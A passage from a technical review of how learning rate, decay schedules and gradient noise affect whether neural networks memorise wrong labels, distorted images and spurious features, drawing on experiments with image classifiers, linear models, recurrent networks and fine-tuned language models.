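The cross-entropy gradient explains the change. An example pulls on the network's output with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to that example's label. Take 100 similar images in a two-class problem, of which 80 have the correct label and 20 the wrong one:

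| Probability of the true class | Pull of the 80 correct labels | Pull of the 20 wrong labels | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 30 towards the true class |
| 0.7 | 24 | 14 | 10 towards the true class |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 19 | 15 towards the wrong class |

At the start of training, every image contributes a gradient of the same size, so the network learns the correct labels, which are the majority. The features that all the images share can raise the probability of the correct class only to 0.8, and at that point the network classifies all 100 images correctly. The loss can fall further only if the network tells the images apart by details unique to each one. A mislabelled image contributes a gradient of size 0.8 to the learning of its own details, and a correctly labelled image only 0.2, so training now mainly fits the wrong labels.

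Liu and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier. Their data form two clusters in many dimensions, with a fixed share of the labels redrawn at random and slightly fewer input coordinates than examples. Gradient descent first moves the classifier towards the correct boundary, so it predicts the true labels of more of the mislabelled examples. Eventually the classifier memorises every wrong label.

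The proof shows that the early phase lasts at least on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, so a rate ten times higher makes this guaranteed minimum ten times shorter. If deep networks behaved like this linear model, a high rate would just make memorisation start sooner. Any protection from high rates must therefore come from something the model leaves out.

### Arithmetic tasks where wrong labels came first

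Language models can also follow the usual order, as the addition experiments of *Reason to Rote* showed.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the reverse order on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. They trained two-layer networks with the full batch on half of all possible pairs, some with wrong answers. In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong answers rose before accuracy on the correct ones. The difference in speed was modest, but it appeared with four optimisers and was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

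The task probably accounts for part of this. Networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorise the training answers first and discover the rule long afterwards, a delay known as grokking. Until then, the network has no shared pattern to help it learn the correct answers faster, so it has to learn correct and wrong answers one by one. This would explain why it learns both equally fast, but not why it learns the wrong answers faster. Liu and Lu suggest that full-batch training repeats the same push at every step, and that each wrong answer receives a larger share of it because there are fewer of them. This explanation is incomplete, since a smaller group also contributes a smaller gradient. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or vanish with small batches, where the push towards any particular wrong label changes from step to step.

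They also report the effect on MNIST, but accidental matches are a simpler explanation there. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one epoch. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, as in the arithmetic task, a network that misclassifies 97.14% of images will match a wrong label by accident 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch, when the network matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones. The higher match rate for wrong labels after the first epoch therefore shows only that the network was worse than chance on the true classes, and the evidence that networks fit wrong labels first is limited to the arithmetic task.

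Memorisation did not erase the rule in these networks. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights, test accuracy was nearly perfect even after training with 80% of the answers wrong. With SGD, the networks generalised noticeably at only one of the settings tried, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001, and test accuracy there was still low after 200,000 epochs.

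### High rates delay memorisation and decay brings it on

The clearest evidence that high learning rates limit the memorisation of wrong labels comes from Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained a 32-layer residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with symmetric label noise, using SGD with momentum 0.9 and batches of 128. In one experiment they kept the learning rate fixed at either 0.2 or 0.02 for 120 epochs. Test accuracy stayed high to the end at 0.2, but at 0.02 it was high early on and then gradually fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

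The run with η = 0.2 had ten times as much training as the other, measured as steps multiplied by η, but had memorised less. The linear model suggests the opposite.

A second experiment ran for 600 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.2, which was divided by ten after 200 and 400 epochs. While the rate was 0.2, the training loss was clearly higher for noisier labels, which means the network was leaving many of them unfitted. By the end, it had fitted the labels even at a noise rate of 90%.

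Tanaka and colleagues then measured how much accuracy this costs, using 120 epochs that started at 0.2 with tenfold cuts after epochs 40 and 80. Their noise rate is the share of labels redrawn from all ten classes, so one redrawn label in ten is correct by chance. The table gives test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy and at the last epoch:

| Noise rate | Labels actually wrong | Best epoch | Last epoch | Loss between them |
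|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 9% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 27% | 88.4% | 72.2% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 45% | 85.0% | 55.3% | 29.7 |
| 70% | 63% | 78.4% | 36.6% | 41.8 |
| 90% | 81% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 20.7 |

With noisy labels, accuracy began to fall around epoch 40, when the learning rate dropped from 0.2 to 0.02. The same schedule did no harm with clean labels. At a noise rate of 50%, the corruption penalty was 8.5 points at the best epoch and 38.1 points at the last.

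Accuracy on the training images, scored against their true classes, shows that memorisation caused the fall. At 50% noise, this accuracy was 88.2% at the best epoch and 57.6% at the last, close to the 55% that a network would score by reproducing every given label. The network therefore predicted the true class of at least 74% of the mislabelled images at the best epoch. At the last epoch it did so for only about 6%, if it had fitted all the correct labels.

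Song, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification*, saw the same behaviour on larger tasks. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with 20% or 40% of the labels replaced by random ones, at learning rates close to 0.1. The losses of correctly labelled images fell, while those of randomly labelled images stayed high and had about the same distribution whatever the noise rate. The network started to fit the random labels when the learning rate was lowered.

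### Why a lower rate releases memorisation

These results are consistent with the stability argument. With momentum 0.9, full-batch training is stable up to a sharpness of 3.8/η, so cutting the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the limit from 19 to 190. If fitting individual wrong labels requires sharp curvature, the lower rate makes those solutions reachable.

Another explanation is mini-batch noise. A high learning rate keeps the weights jittering, and updates from thousands of other images may undo the small adjustments that fit one image. Cutting the rate reduces the jitter and lets these adjustments build up. Song and colleagues lean towards a mixture of the two explanations, suggesting that large steps favour solutions that withstand random shifts in the weights.

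Neither group measured sharpness, so their experiments cannot distinguish between the explanations. The experiments also do not show that high learning rates prevent memorisation permanently. The longest period at a rate of 0.2 was 200 epochs, and over that time a network that fits wrong labels very slowly would look the same as one that never fits them.

### The best rate when training also corrects the labels

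Tanaka and colleagues used the delay to repair the labels. In the first stage, the network trains at a constant high learning rate for 200 epochs. From epoch 70 onwards, the method replaces every label with the network's predicted probabilities, averaged over the previous ten epochs. One penalty keeps the labels from collapsing into a single class, and another pushes each label towards one definite class. In the second stage, a fresh network trains on the repaired labels with the usual learning rate decay.

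| Noise rate | Learning rate chosen for the first stage | Last-epoch accuracy, ordinary training | Last-epoch accuracy, repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 0.02 | 87.0% | 92.9% |
| 30% | 0.03 | 72.2% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 0.04 | 55.3% | 89.8% |
| 70% | 0.08 | 36.6% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 0.12 | 20.4% | 58.3% |

The chosen learning rate rises twelvefold from clean data to 90% noise. This makes sense for the method, because the network can correct labels only while its predictions differ from them, and when more labels are wrong it has to avoid memorising more of them.

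However, several learning rates can work almost equally well. At 70% noise, rates of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1 gave validation accuracies within 0.1 points of each other, while accuracy was 6 points lower at 0.005 and 1.7 points lower at 0.2. At 30% noise, 0.05 did slightly better than the chosen 0.03. The highest rate, 0.2, was never the best, although it had protected accuracy in the run without label correction. A rate that prevents memorisation can still be too high for the model to learn the classes well.

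The timing of label replacement matters more than the exact learning rate. At 70% label noise, replacing labels from the first epoch gave 38.0% validation accuracy, compared with 84.7% when replacement began at epoch 50. Early replacement does worse because the network has learned nothing yet, so it replaces wrong labels with guesses.

### When more label noise calls for a lower rate

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion about the best learning rate. They kept all the correctly labelled examples and added α randomly labelled ones for each. With α = 100, a small convolutional network still classified more than 90% of MNIST test images correctly. With α = 10, a 101-layer residual network reached about 85% on CIFAR-10.

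Networks can learn the correct classes from mostly wrong labels because random labels are spread evenly across the classes, which leaves the true class with the most. With ten classes and ten random labels for each correct one (α = 10), the true class receives 2/11 of an image's labels on average, and each other class receives 1/11. A network minimises its loss on new images labelled in the same way by giving the true class a probability of 18% and every other class 9%. Such a network has little confidence and a high training loss, but its top choice is always right.

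The gradients from randomly labelled examples only partly cancel within one batch, which leaves an error in the batch's average gradient. A batch of 128 at α = 10 holds about 12 examples whose labels are certainly correct and 116 with random labels. Rolnick and colleagues describe the effect as a smaller effective batch size, because only a few of the examples provide useful signal.

Diluting the data elevenfold with randomly labelled examples makes the useful part of the average gradient eleven times smaller. If random labels add about as much noise per example as correct ones, restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would take a batch about 121 times as large, because averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the batch size.

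They tested the idea on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256, and label noise reduced accuracy less when batches were larger. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the clean images with a loss that includes the average effect of random labels. Accuracy then did not fall as α increased. In this setting, wrong labels reduced accuracy only by adding error to each gradient estimate.

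A lower learning rate has a similar effect to a larger batch. With smaller steps, the gradients average over more batches before the weights move far, and the residual error derived earlier for noisy gradients shrinks. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, the best rate fell as they added random labels. The best rate on clean data, 1, made training unstable once the data contained random labels. They used AdaDelta, which rescales the step for each weight, so these rates are not comparable with those of Tanaka and colleagues.

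The effect of wrongly labelled images also depended on their source. Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled images from three sources and trained a six-layer network on each mixture. Images from CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy about half as much as images from CIFAR-10 itself, and white noise with the same average and variance as real pixels caused no noticeable drop at any level of dilution. Theunissen and colleagues found the same for noise images mixed with handwritten digits.

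### How the two designs differ

| | Tanaka and colleagues | Rolnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdaDelta |
| Source of wrong labels | replace correct ones | added to a fixed set of correct ones |
| Images | each appears once, with one label | most appear many times, with different labels |
| Reported accuracy | best epoch and last epoch | after training, at the best of several rates |
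| Label correction | yes, where the best rate rises with noise | no |

The way wrong labels enter the training data has a large effect on accuracy. Rolnick and colleagues added ten random labels for each clean one, which made about 82% of the labels wrong, and their network reached about 85% accuracy. Tanaka and colleagues used a noise rate of 90%, which made 81% of the labels wrong, but their network reached only 41.1% at its best epoch. The networks differed, which explains part of the gap. Rolnick and colleagues also kept a correct label for every original image, while Tanaka and colleagues left only a tenth of the labels untouched.

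Networks also could not fully memorise the training data in Rolnick and colleagues' main runs. The wrong labels were attached to reused images, so the same picture could be labelled as a cat, a ship and a truck. A network gives one output per image, so it cannot match all of these labels. In a check on a subset of MNIST, they used new images for the wrong labels, and accuracy was essentially the same. They did not report whether the best learning rate changed.

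Tanaka and colleagues' results may differ from Rolnick and colleagues' because wrong labels do two kinds of damage. This is an inference from the designs of the experiments, and no experiment has tested it directly. Networks can memorise wrong labels, which happens when each image has one fixed label and training passes over it many times. A high learning rate delays this. Wrong labels also add error to every gradient, which matters most when the correct signal is weak and the network cannot memorise the labels. A low rate or a large batch reduces this error. Tanaka and colleagues' runs mainly show the first kind of damage, and Rolnick and colleagues' runs mainly show the second.

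Testing this would require varying the optimiser, the learning rate, the decay schedule and the source of the wrong labels together, and no study seems to have done so. The closest is *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026), which compares several networks with and without batch normalisation when 5% to 30% of the labels are corrupted, and repeats the comparison at another learning rate and with other batch sizes and optimisers. At a learning rate of 0.001, the networks without batch normalisation fitted the corrupted labels less well in 18 of 20 cases. The study varies these settings to check its finding about batch normalisation, and does not show how the best learning rate changes with label noise.

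### Halving the rate at the edge of stability

In the branching experiment of Kwag and colleagues, halving the learning rate slowed the fitting of mislabelled images and sped up the learning of typical ones. This appears to contradict the result of Tanaka and colleagues, whose network began to memorise when the rate fell.

Kwag and colleagues measured how closely each group's gradient aligned with the sharpest direction, which determines whether the group gains from self-stabilisation. Just after the network reached the edge of stability, the squared cosine of the angle between them was 0.47 for mislabelled images and 0.02 for typical ones, where 1 means perfect alignment. Halving the learning rate removes the gain from self-stabilisation until the sharpness has risen to its new threshold.

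The experiment is small. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and separated only two classes, and the 50 wrong labels were 0.5% of the data, compared with 9% to 81% in the runs of Tanaka and colleagues. Training used the full batch, so mini-batch noise could not have produced the effect. Halving the learning rate η also halves ordinary progress per step, so the typical images did not necessarily improve faster when progress is measured by steps alone instead of steps multiplied by η.

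The finding also changed with the data. On a 32-by-32-pixel version of ImageNet with two or three classes, the mislabelled images were among the groups that improved faster after the learning rate was cut. Only images that Kwag and colleagues had artificially moved away from the other classes gained from staying at the edge. With five or ten classes, every group gained from the lower rate.

The two experiments also measure different things. Kwag and colleagues compared short-term speeds before the halved-rate copy reached its new threshold. Tanaka and colleagues cut the rate tenfold and trained for another 80 epochs, long enough for a network to fit wrong labels even if it started slowly. A cut can therefore slow memorisation briefly and still allow much more of it later, though nobody has shown both effects in the same run.

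### Language models

Recent work on language models mostly finds that higher learning rates lead to more memorisation, but it concerns correct training text, not wrong labels.

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the model reproduced less than 70% of its training data after ten epochs. It memorised faster at 2 × 10⁻⁴ than at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Low rates also led to memorisation if training went on long enough. Ten epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁶ amount to only a tenth of an epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁴, measured as steps multiplied by learning rate, so much of the difference may come from the amount of training.

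*TRAP* (2026) addresses this objection. In 14 of 15 series of runs, the memorisation of private text rose with the learning rate. On a set of essays, training at the smallest rate led to the least memorisation although it lasted longest (nine to ten epochs for a model with 70 million weights, against three to five at the higher rates). On a set of medical cases, the smaller rate also led to less leakage at every level of fit to the training data. The size of the effect depended on the score used to measure memorisation. A higher rate makes a model more confident about everything it trained on, which registers as memorisation in a score based on the probability of the private text.

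These results conflict with those on images, but private details differ from wrong labels. A wrong label on a cat photograph contradicts the pattern in thousands of correctly labelled cat photographs, which makes the label harder to learn. No shared pattern contradicts a name or an address, so a language model can learn it without this obstacle.

The effect of the learning rate on the memorisation of wrong labels in language models remains largely untested, and studies have looked at other factors instead. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on noisy labels to find names in text. The model first fitted the data, then levelled off, and only then memorised the errors. The paper also cites a 2024 comparison by Kim and colleagues, who found that LoRA and similar methods usually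 resist label noise better than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. They attribute this to the small number of directions in which LoRA can change the model.

### Choosing between decay and early stopping

Learning rate decay reduces the residual error that a network keeps at a high rate, but it also brings on memorisation when labels are noisy. Song and colleagues state that networks start to fit mislabelled images as the rate falls, even though low rates are crucial for good results on clean data.

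Early stopping is the simplest way to limit the memorisation of wrong labels. In Tanaka and colleagues' runs at 50% label noise, stopping at the best epoch gave 85.0% test accuracy, compared with 55.3% at the end of training. But stopping early also leaves the network less time to learn unusual images with correct labels. Retraining on repaired labels gave 89.8%.

Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the training loss cannot indicate this, because it keeps falling as the network memorises. They picked the best epoch with a validation set whose labels must have been clean, since the network scored 85% on it when 63% of the training labels were wrong.

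A validation set with noisy labels can also work when the noise is symmetric. If a share r of the labels in a ten-class task are redrawn at random, a network with clean accuracy a scores (1 − r)a + r/10 on average on the noisy labels. At r = 0.5, clean accuracies of 85.0% and 55.3% become 47.5% and 32.7%. The fall is half as large but still obvious, though small differences near the peak are harder to see.

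A better option is to deal with the wrong labels while the learning rate is still high, and decay the rate afterwards. Song and colleagues do this by removing suspicious images partway through training. To estimate the losses that randomly labelled images would have, they repeatedly feed random numbers through the network's last layer, pair the output with a random label and compute the loss. They then remove every training image whose loss is above the 10th percentile of these losses, and continue training on the rest.

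With 40% of the labels redrawn, removing images during training raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.2% to 74.8% on ImageNet. On clean ImageNet, accuracy was 78.7% with or without removal. Removal worked early in training, while the learning rate was high, but did poorly after the rate had fallen. In the CIFAR experiments, it took place at epoch 75 of 200, when the rate under a standard cosine schedule would still be 69% of its starting value. By epoch 150, it would be only 15%.

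Liu and colleagues leave the dataset unchanged and add a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the network's own earlier predictions. For correctly labelled images, this term keeps the gradient from vanishing once the network is confident. For mislabelled images, it cancels much of the gradient towards the wrong label. The method still depends on an early phase of training in which the network's predictions are mostly right.

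Errors in real datasets may be less damaging than these tests suggest. Clothing1M is a set of a million shop photographs with automatically generated labels, and about 38% of the labels are wrong. Tanaka and colleagues trained a network on it for ten epochs, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and accuracy fell only from 69.15% at the best epoch to 66.76% at the last. Repairing the labels raised accuracy to 72.2%. The network saw each wrong label only ten times, which left little opportunity to memorise it.

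Removing images by their loss also removes some that are correctly labelled. On the CIFAR sets, 8% to 12% of the images that Song and colleagues' method flagged had correct labels. These are likely to be the difficult images, which a network learns late for the same reason that it fits wrong labels late.

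## Learning rate when the inputs are distorted

Fitting a wrong label harms generalisation because the label contradicts the pattern in the correctly labelled data. When the label is correct but the image is distorted, the harm depends on the kind of distortion. Blur or mild pixel noise weakens the signal, and the network may fit the noise instead. Replacing the image with random values removes the signal, so the network can only memorise the label. A distortion associated with one class, such as fog in most photographs of ships, adds a misleading pattern that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere.

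### What the distortion leaves in the image

Of the four ways in which Huang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 training data, one was random labels. The other three damage the image and keep its label:

- Gaussian images are random values with the same mean and standard deviation as real images, so nothing of the object remains.
- Random pixels come from shuffling each image in its own random order, which keeps the overall colours and destroys the shapes.
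- Shuffled pixels come from shuffling every affected image in the same order. No information is lost, since one fixed rearrangement would restore them all, but neighbouring pixels no longer belong together, and convolutional networks depend on neighbouring pixels.

Early stopping helped only with random labels. With the three image distortions, it could considerably reduce accuracy on clean images, probably because the network was still learning from the undamaged 60% of the images and fitting the damaged ones did not undo that learning.

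Memorising damaged images still reduces accuracy on clean ones. Huang and colleagues also tried a training method that gradually replaces each label with the network's own predictions. With this method, training accuracy levelled off near the share of undamaged data, and final accuracy on clean images was higher than with ordinary training under all four kinds of corruption.

Theunissen and colleagues measured each image's margin, the shortest distance it has to move before the network changes its prediction. If two images with different labels lie 5 units apart and the network fits both, the class boundary passes between them, so at least one of the two margins is 2.5 or less. A wrong label puts such a pair in the middle of a class. In the experiments, wrong labels shrank the margins of both correctly labelled and mislabelled images.

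Noise images barely affected the margins of clean images, particularly in large networks. Among the handwritten digits, they were at least 10 units from any example with a different label. Noise images did more harm in CIFAR-10, where they were closer to examples with a different label. Replacing 10% of the photographs with them noticeably raised the error on held-out photographs.

Neither study compared learning rates. The evidence for mild pixel noise is also limited, since Bisla and colleagues used only one learning rate and SAM did little to reduce the damage. Most of the experiments that vary the learning rate concern misleading patterns.

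### A patch that small steps memorise first

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2020) added a 7-by-7-pixel patch to the centre of 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and left the other 10,000 unpatched. The patch was a random pattern that varied slightly by class, so it revealed the label. For the patched images, the network received the photograph with the patch 80% of the time and the patch alone 20% of the time.

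One network trained for 60 epochs at a learning rate of 0.004. Another started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 after 30 epochs. The network with the small rate learned the patch almost at once, while the other ignored it until the rate fell. Li and colleagues also trained both ways without any patches, on the full set and on 10,000 images. Accuracy on clean validation images was:

| Training data | Small rate | Large rate, then decay |
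|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images, no patches | 83% | 90% |
| 50,000 images, 40,000 of them with patches | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| 10,000 images, no patches | 65% | 76% |

Corruption lowered accuracy by about 13 points with the small learning rate and 2 points with the large one. The small-rate network did little better than one trained on only 10,000 images, so it had learned hardly anything about the objects in the patched photographs. On validation images that included patches, the small-rate network scored 92.8% and the large-rate network 95.4%, so most of the loss in accuracy appeared only when the patch was missing.

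### Why the order of learning matters

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for a two-layer network and inputs with two kinds of pattern. The first represents the object, and a flat boundary separates its two classes, but the inputs are so noisy that locating the boundary takes many examples. The second represents the patch and consists of three nearly identical directions, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, where z has the label +1 and the other two have the label −1. A few examples are enough to learn it, but only a function that bends sharply can fit it.

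Suppose 20% of the examples contain only the object, 20% only the patch and 60% both. With a small learning rate, the network soon learns to recognise the patch and fits every example that contains one. The loss on these examples becomes small, so their gradients shrink before the network has learned much about the objects in them. It then has to learn the object from the 20% of examples that have no patch.

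With a large learning rate, noise in the updates keeps changing which hidden units are active. Li and colleagues proved that the output at z then stays almost equal to the average of the outputs at z − ζ and z + ζ. The network therefore cannot make the output positive at z and negative at both z − ζ and z + ζ, which it would need to do to learn the patch. Instead, it learns the object from all 80% of the examples that contain it. After the learning rate falls, the noise no longer prevents this pattern of outputs, and the network learns the patch too. Few units switch on or off in this phase, so the network keeps what it has learned about the object.

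The formal version uses d coordinates and d/κ² examples, of which a fraction p = κ²/2 contain only the object. With d = 1,000 and κ = 0.1, only 500 of the 100,000 examples are object-only, too few to locate a boundary in 1,000 dimensions. The test error is at least proportional to p for the small learning rate and at most proportional to pκ for the large one, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and the constants, the bound for the large rate is ten times smaller in this example.

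The proof adds Gaussian noise to every gradient in place of mini-batch noise, and the benefit comes from this noise rather than from the 2/η limit on sharpness. An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. When they kept the small rate but added noise to the hidden activations during the first 30 epochs, accuracy on clean images rose from 69.9% to 81.4%, about two thirds of the way to the large-rate result.

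Learning-rate decay allowed memorisation here, as it did in Tanaka and colleagues' experiments with mislabelled images. The memorisation was harmless here because the patch agrees with the correct label, whereas a wrong label conflicts with what the network has already learned.

### How oscillation can teach a weak signal

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, studied a case in which the oscillations themselves help. Every input contains a weak signal that reveals its class. Most inputs also contain a strong signal, and the rest is random noise. The weak signal could be an object's shape and the strong one a typical background. A network that relies on the strong signal fails on inputs that lack it.

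One hidden unit can show the mechanism. Suppose its output on an example with label 1 is a² + b², where a is the response to a strong signal of length 1 and b is the response to a weak signal of length 0.2. The output falls short of the label by e = 1 − a² − b². With squared error and learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies a by 1 + 2ηe and b by 1 + 0.08ηe.

Training starts at a = 0.05 and b = 0.01. At η = 0.1, a grows until the output reaches 1 and both responses stop changing. By then b has grown by less than 15%. At η = 0.6 the output cannot settle at 1 using the strong signal alone, because the sharpness there is 4, above the threshold of 2/0.6, or about 3.3. The output soon alternates between about 1.30 and 0.53.

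The output exceeds the label by 0.30 on one step and falls short by 0.47 on the next, so the errors do not cancel. They differ in size because the response a is multiplied by a factor on each step, and it returns to the same value only if the two factors, here 0.64 and 1.56, multiply to 1. For b, the same errors give factors of 0.986 and 1.022, so b grows by almost 0.8% every two steps. As b contributes more of the output, the sharpness falls, and the oscillation dies out when b² is about 0.17. An input with only the weak signal then gets an output of 0.17, which has the right sign. At η = 0.1 it gets about 0.0001, which a little noise can outweigh.

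Lu and colleagues proved that this also happens with many training examples, several hidden units and noisy inputs. With oscillation, the response to the weak signal grows to at least a fixed size. At a small learning rate, the response stays about as small as it was at the start, so the network does no better than chance on inputs without the strong signal. If 12.5% of two-class test inputs lack the strong signal, this lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

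The theorem assumes the oscillation instead of deriving it, by requiring the output on examples with the strong signal to stay at least a fixed distance from the label throughout training. In the one-unit example this takes a learning rate above 0.5, but the theorem's range of rates would end at 0.4, so it is unclear when the assumption holds. The simulation also falls outside the theorem's conditions. Its weak signal is a fifth as long as the strong one, while the theorem requires a hundredth or less, and its large learning rate of 1.2 is above the permitted range of 0.5 to 0.8. In the simulation, the weak signal grew at a rate of 1.2 but not at 0.1.

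The theorem also requires the squared length of the noise to be at most n times that of the weak signal, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. The limit grows with n because all the examples reinforce the same weak signal, whereas each has its own noise. In the simulation, the squared length of the noise is 0.64, which is below the limit of 16 × 0.16 = 2.56.

### Distortions that predict the label in training

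Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested misleading patterns on a much larger scale. Each of their datasets has an easy feature that usually matches the label in training and carries no information in the test set. In Corrupted CIFAR-10 the easy feature is the type of distortion, so that most training images of one class might be blurred and most of another noisy. They trained networks at a constant learning rate until they fitted every training example. For ResNet-18, the lowest and highest test accuracies across learning rates were:

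| Dataset | Easy feature | Training images that contradict it | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour of the digit | 2.5% | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | a second, brighter digit | 2.5% | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | a digit beside the photograph | 10% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | type of distortion | 10% | 35.2% | 47.8% |

The lowest learning rate tested was 0.001 and the highest was between 0.1 and 0.5. Larger rates generally gave higher accuracy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 12.6 points, but even the best rate left more than half of the test images misclassified. The gain also depended on the network. On Colored MNIST, it was about 31 points for the deeper ResNet-50 and 3 points for a fully connected network. On MNIST-CIFAR, a fully connected network gained only 0.1 points, though over a narrower range of rates.

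Other settings that add gradient noise worked almost as well as a large learning rate. On MNIST-CIFAR, Barsbey and colleagues reached a best accuracy of 46.2% by varying the batch size and 46.4% by varying momentum. An adaptive version of SAM came within about a percentage point of the best learning rate on the two datasets of digits but reached only 34.1% on MNIST-CIFAR, so seeking flatness directly is not always a substitute for a large learning rate.

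### Confident errors on atypical examples

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the gain to the few training images that contradict the easy feature. A network learns the easy feature first, so it classifies most images correctly but gets these few wrong. Large steps make the network's output scores grow quickly, which makes these errors very confident.

The effect on the loss is easy to calculate. Take 1,000 images in two classes, of which 975 match the easy feature and 25 contradict it. Suppose the network follows the feature on every image and scores its chosen class higher by k. With the cross-entropy loss, the 25 contradicting images account for:

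| Score difference k | Share of the loss | Share of the pull on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% |

Once the scores are large, the 2.5% of images that contradict the easy feature dominate training, and their gradients push the network away from that feature. Their share of the gradient grows more slowly than their share of the loss, because the gradient of an image's loss with respect to its score never exceeds 1 in size. By this account, a network trained at a small learning rate keeps relying on the easy feature and memorises the contradicting images one by one.

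Two findings fit this explanation. The contradicting images' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with final test accuracy. On ordinary CIFAR-10, starting at a rate of 0.1 and dropping to 0.001 gave almost the full benefit after only 1,000 steps, or about two epochs. Neither finding shows that the shift in the loss causes the gain, and Barsbey and colleagues describe their explanation as incomplete. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a related mechanism, in which examples that follow a shortcut produce little gradient once the network has fully learned it, so the minority that contradict it gain influence.

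The same mechanism could be harmful when labels are wrong. A mislabelled photograph also contradicts a confident prediction and has a high loss, so large steps would give it more influence too. That would match the result of Kwag and colleagues, whose network fitted mislabelled images faster at the edge of stability. The datasets of Barsbey and colleagues contain atypical images with correct labels, for which extra influence is useful. They did not test data with both misleading patterns and wrong labels, where the two effects would compete.

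### Flatter minima that fail on longer sequences

Large steps can also make a network worse on test data that differ from the training data. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, trained linear recurrent networks, which read a sequence one value at a time and keep a summary of it in a hidden state h. At each step the network updates h to W₁h + W₂y, where y is the latest value, and predicts the next value as W₃h. Its prediction is therefore a weighted sum of all past values, and the weight on a value from i steps ago is

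Mᵢ = W₃W₁ⁱW₂

If training sequences have T steps, the loss depends only on the weights M₀ to Mₜ₋₁. When the hidden state is large enough, all the solutions with the lowest training loss share these T weights, so they make identical predictions on sequences of up to T steps. Their predictions on longer sequences can differ without limit, because later weights depend on the eigenvalues of W₁. If W₁ has a single eigenvalue of 0.99, the weight on a value 1,000 steps back shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size, whereas with 1.01 it grows about 21,000-fold and the predictions become extremely large.

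Kamber and Parhi trained on 16,384 sequences with T = 4, 8 or 16, using full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights at every learning rate. They tested on sequences of 10,000 steps. Runs at rates of 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability and came close to the best possible predictor. Every run that reached the edge failed on long sequences, with errors that either levelled off too high or grew without bound. Among these runs, larger rates led to flatter minima, larger eigenvalues and worse predictions.

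They suggest that a high learning rate rules out minima with small eigenvalues because these are necessarily sharper. This is still a hypothesis, since they did not prove that the flattest solution for a given eigenvalue gets flatter as the eigenvalue grows. They did prove that the eigenvalues that affect the predictions can be arbitrarily large among the best solutions, and that rescaling W₂ and W₃ can make any of those solutions arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

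The result is a clear counterexample to the claim that flatter minima generalise better when the test data differ from the training data. The training loss did not determine the behaviour on long sequences, and large steps selected a bad solution. The result gives no evidence about whether large steps prevent a network from fitting noise, because all the solutions made the same predictions at every length seen in training and so fitted the random noise in the sequences equally. They also had little capacity to fit it, since at T = 16 the shared weights amount to 64 numbers, estimated from more than 500,000 target values.

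The harm may also be specific to recurrent networks. Kamber and Parhi cite a 2022 study by Anil and colleagues, who found that larger learning rates helped transformers handle sequences longer than those in training.
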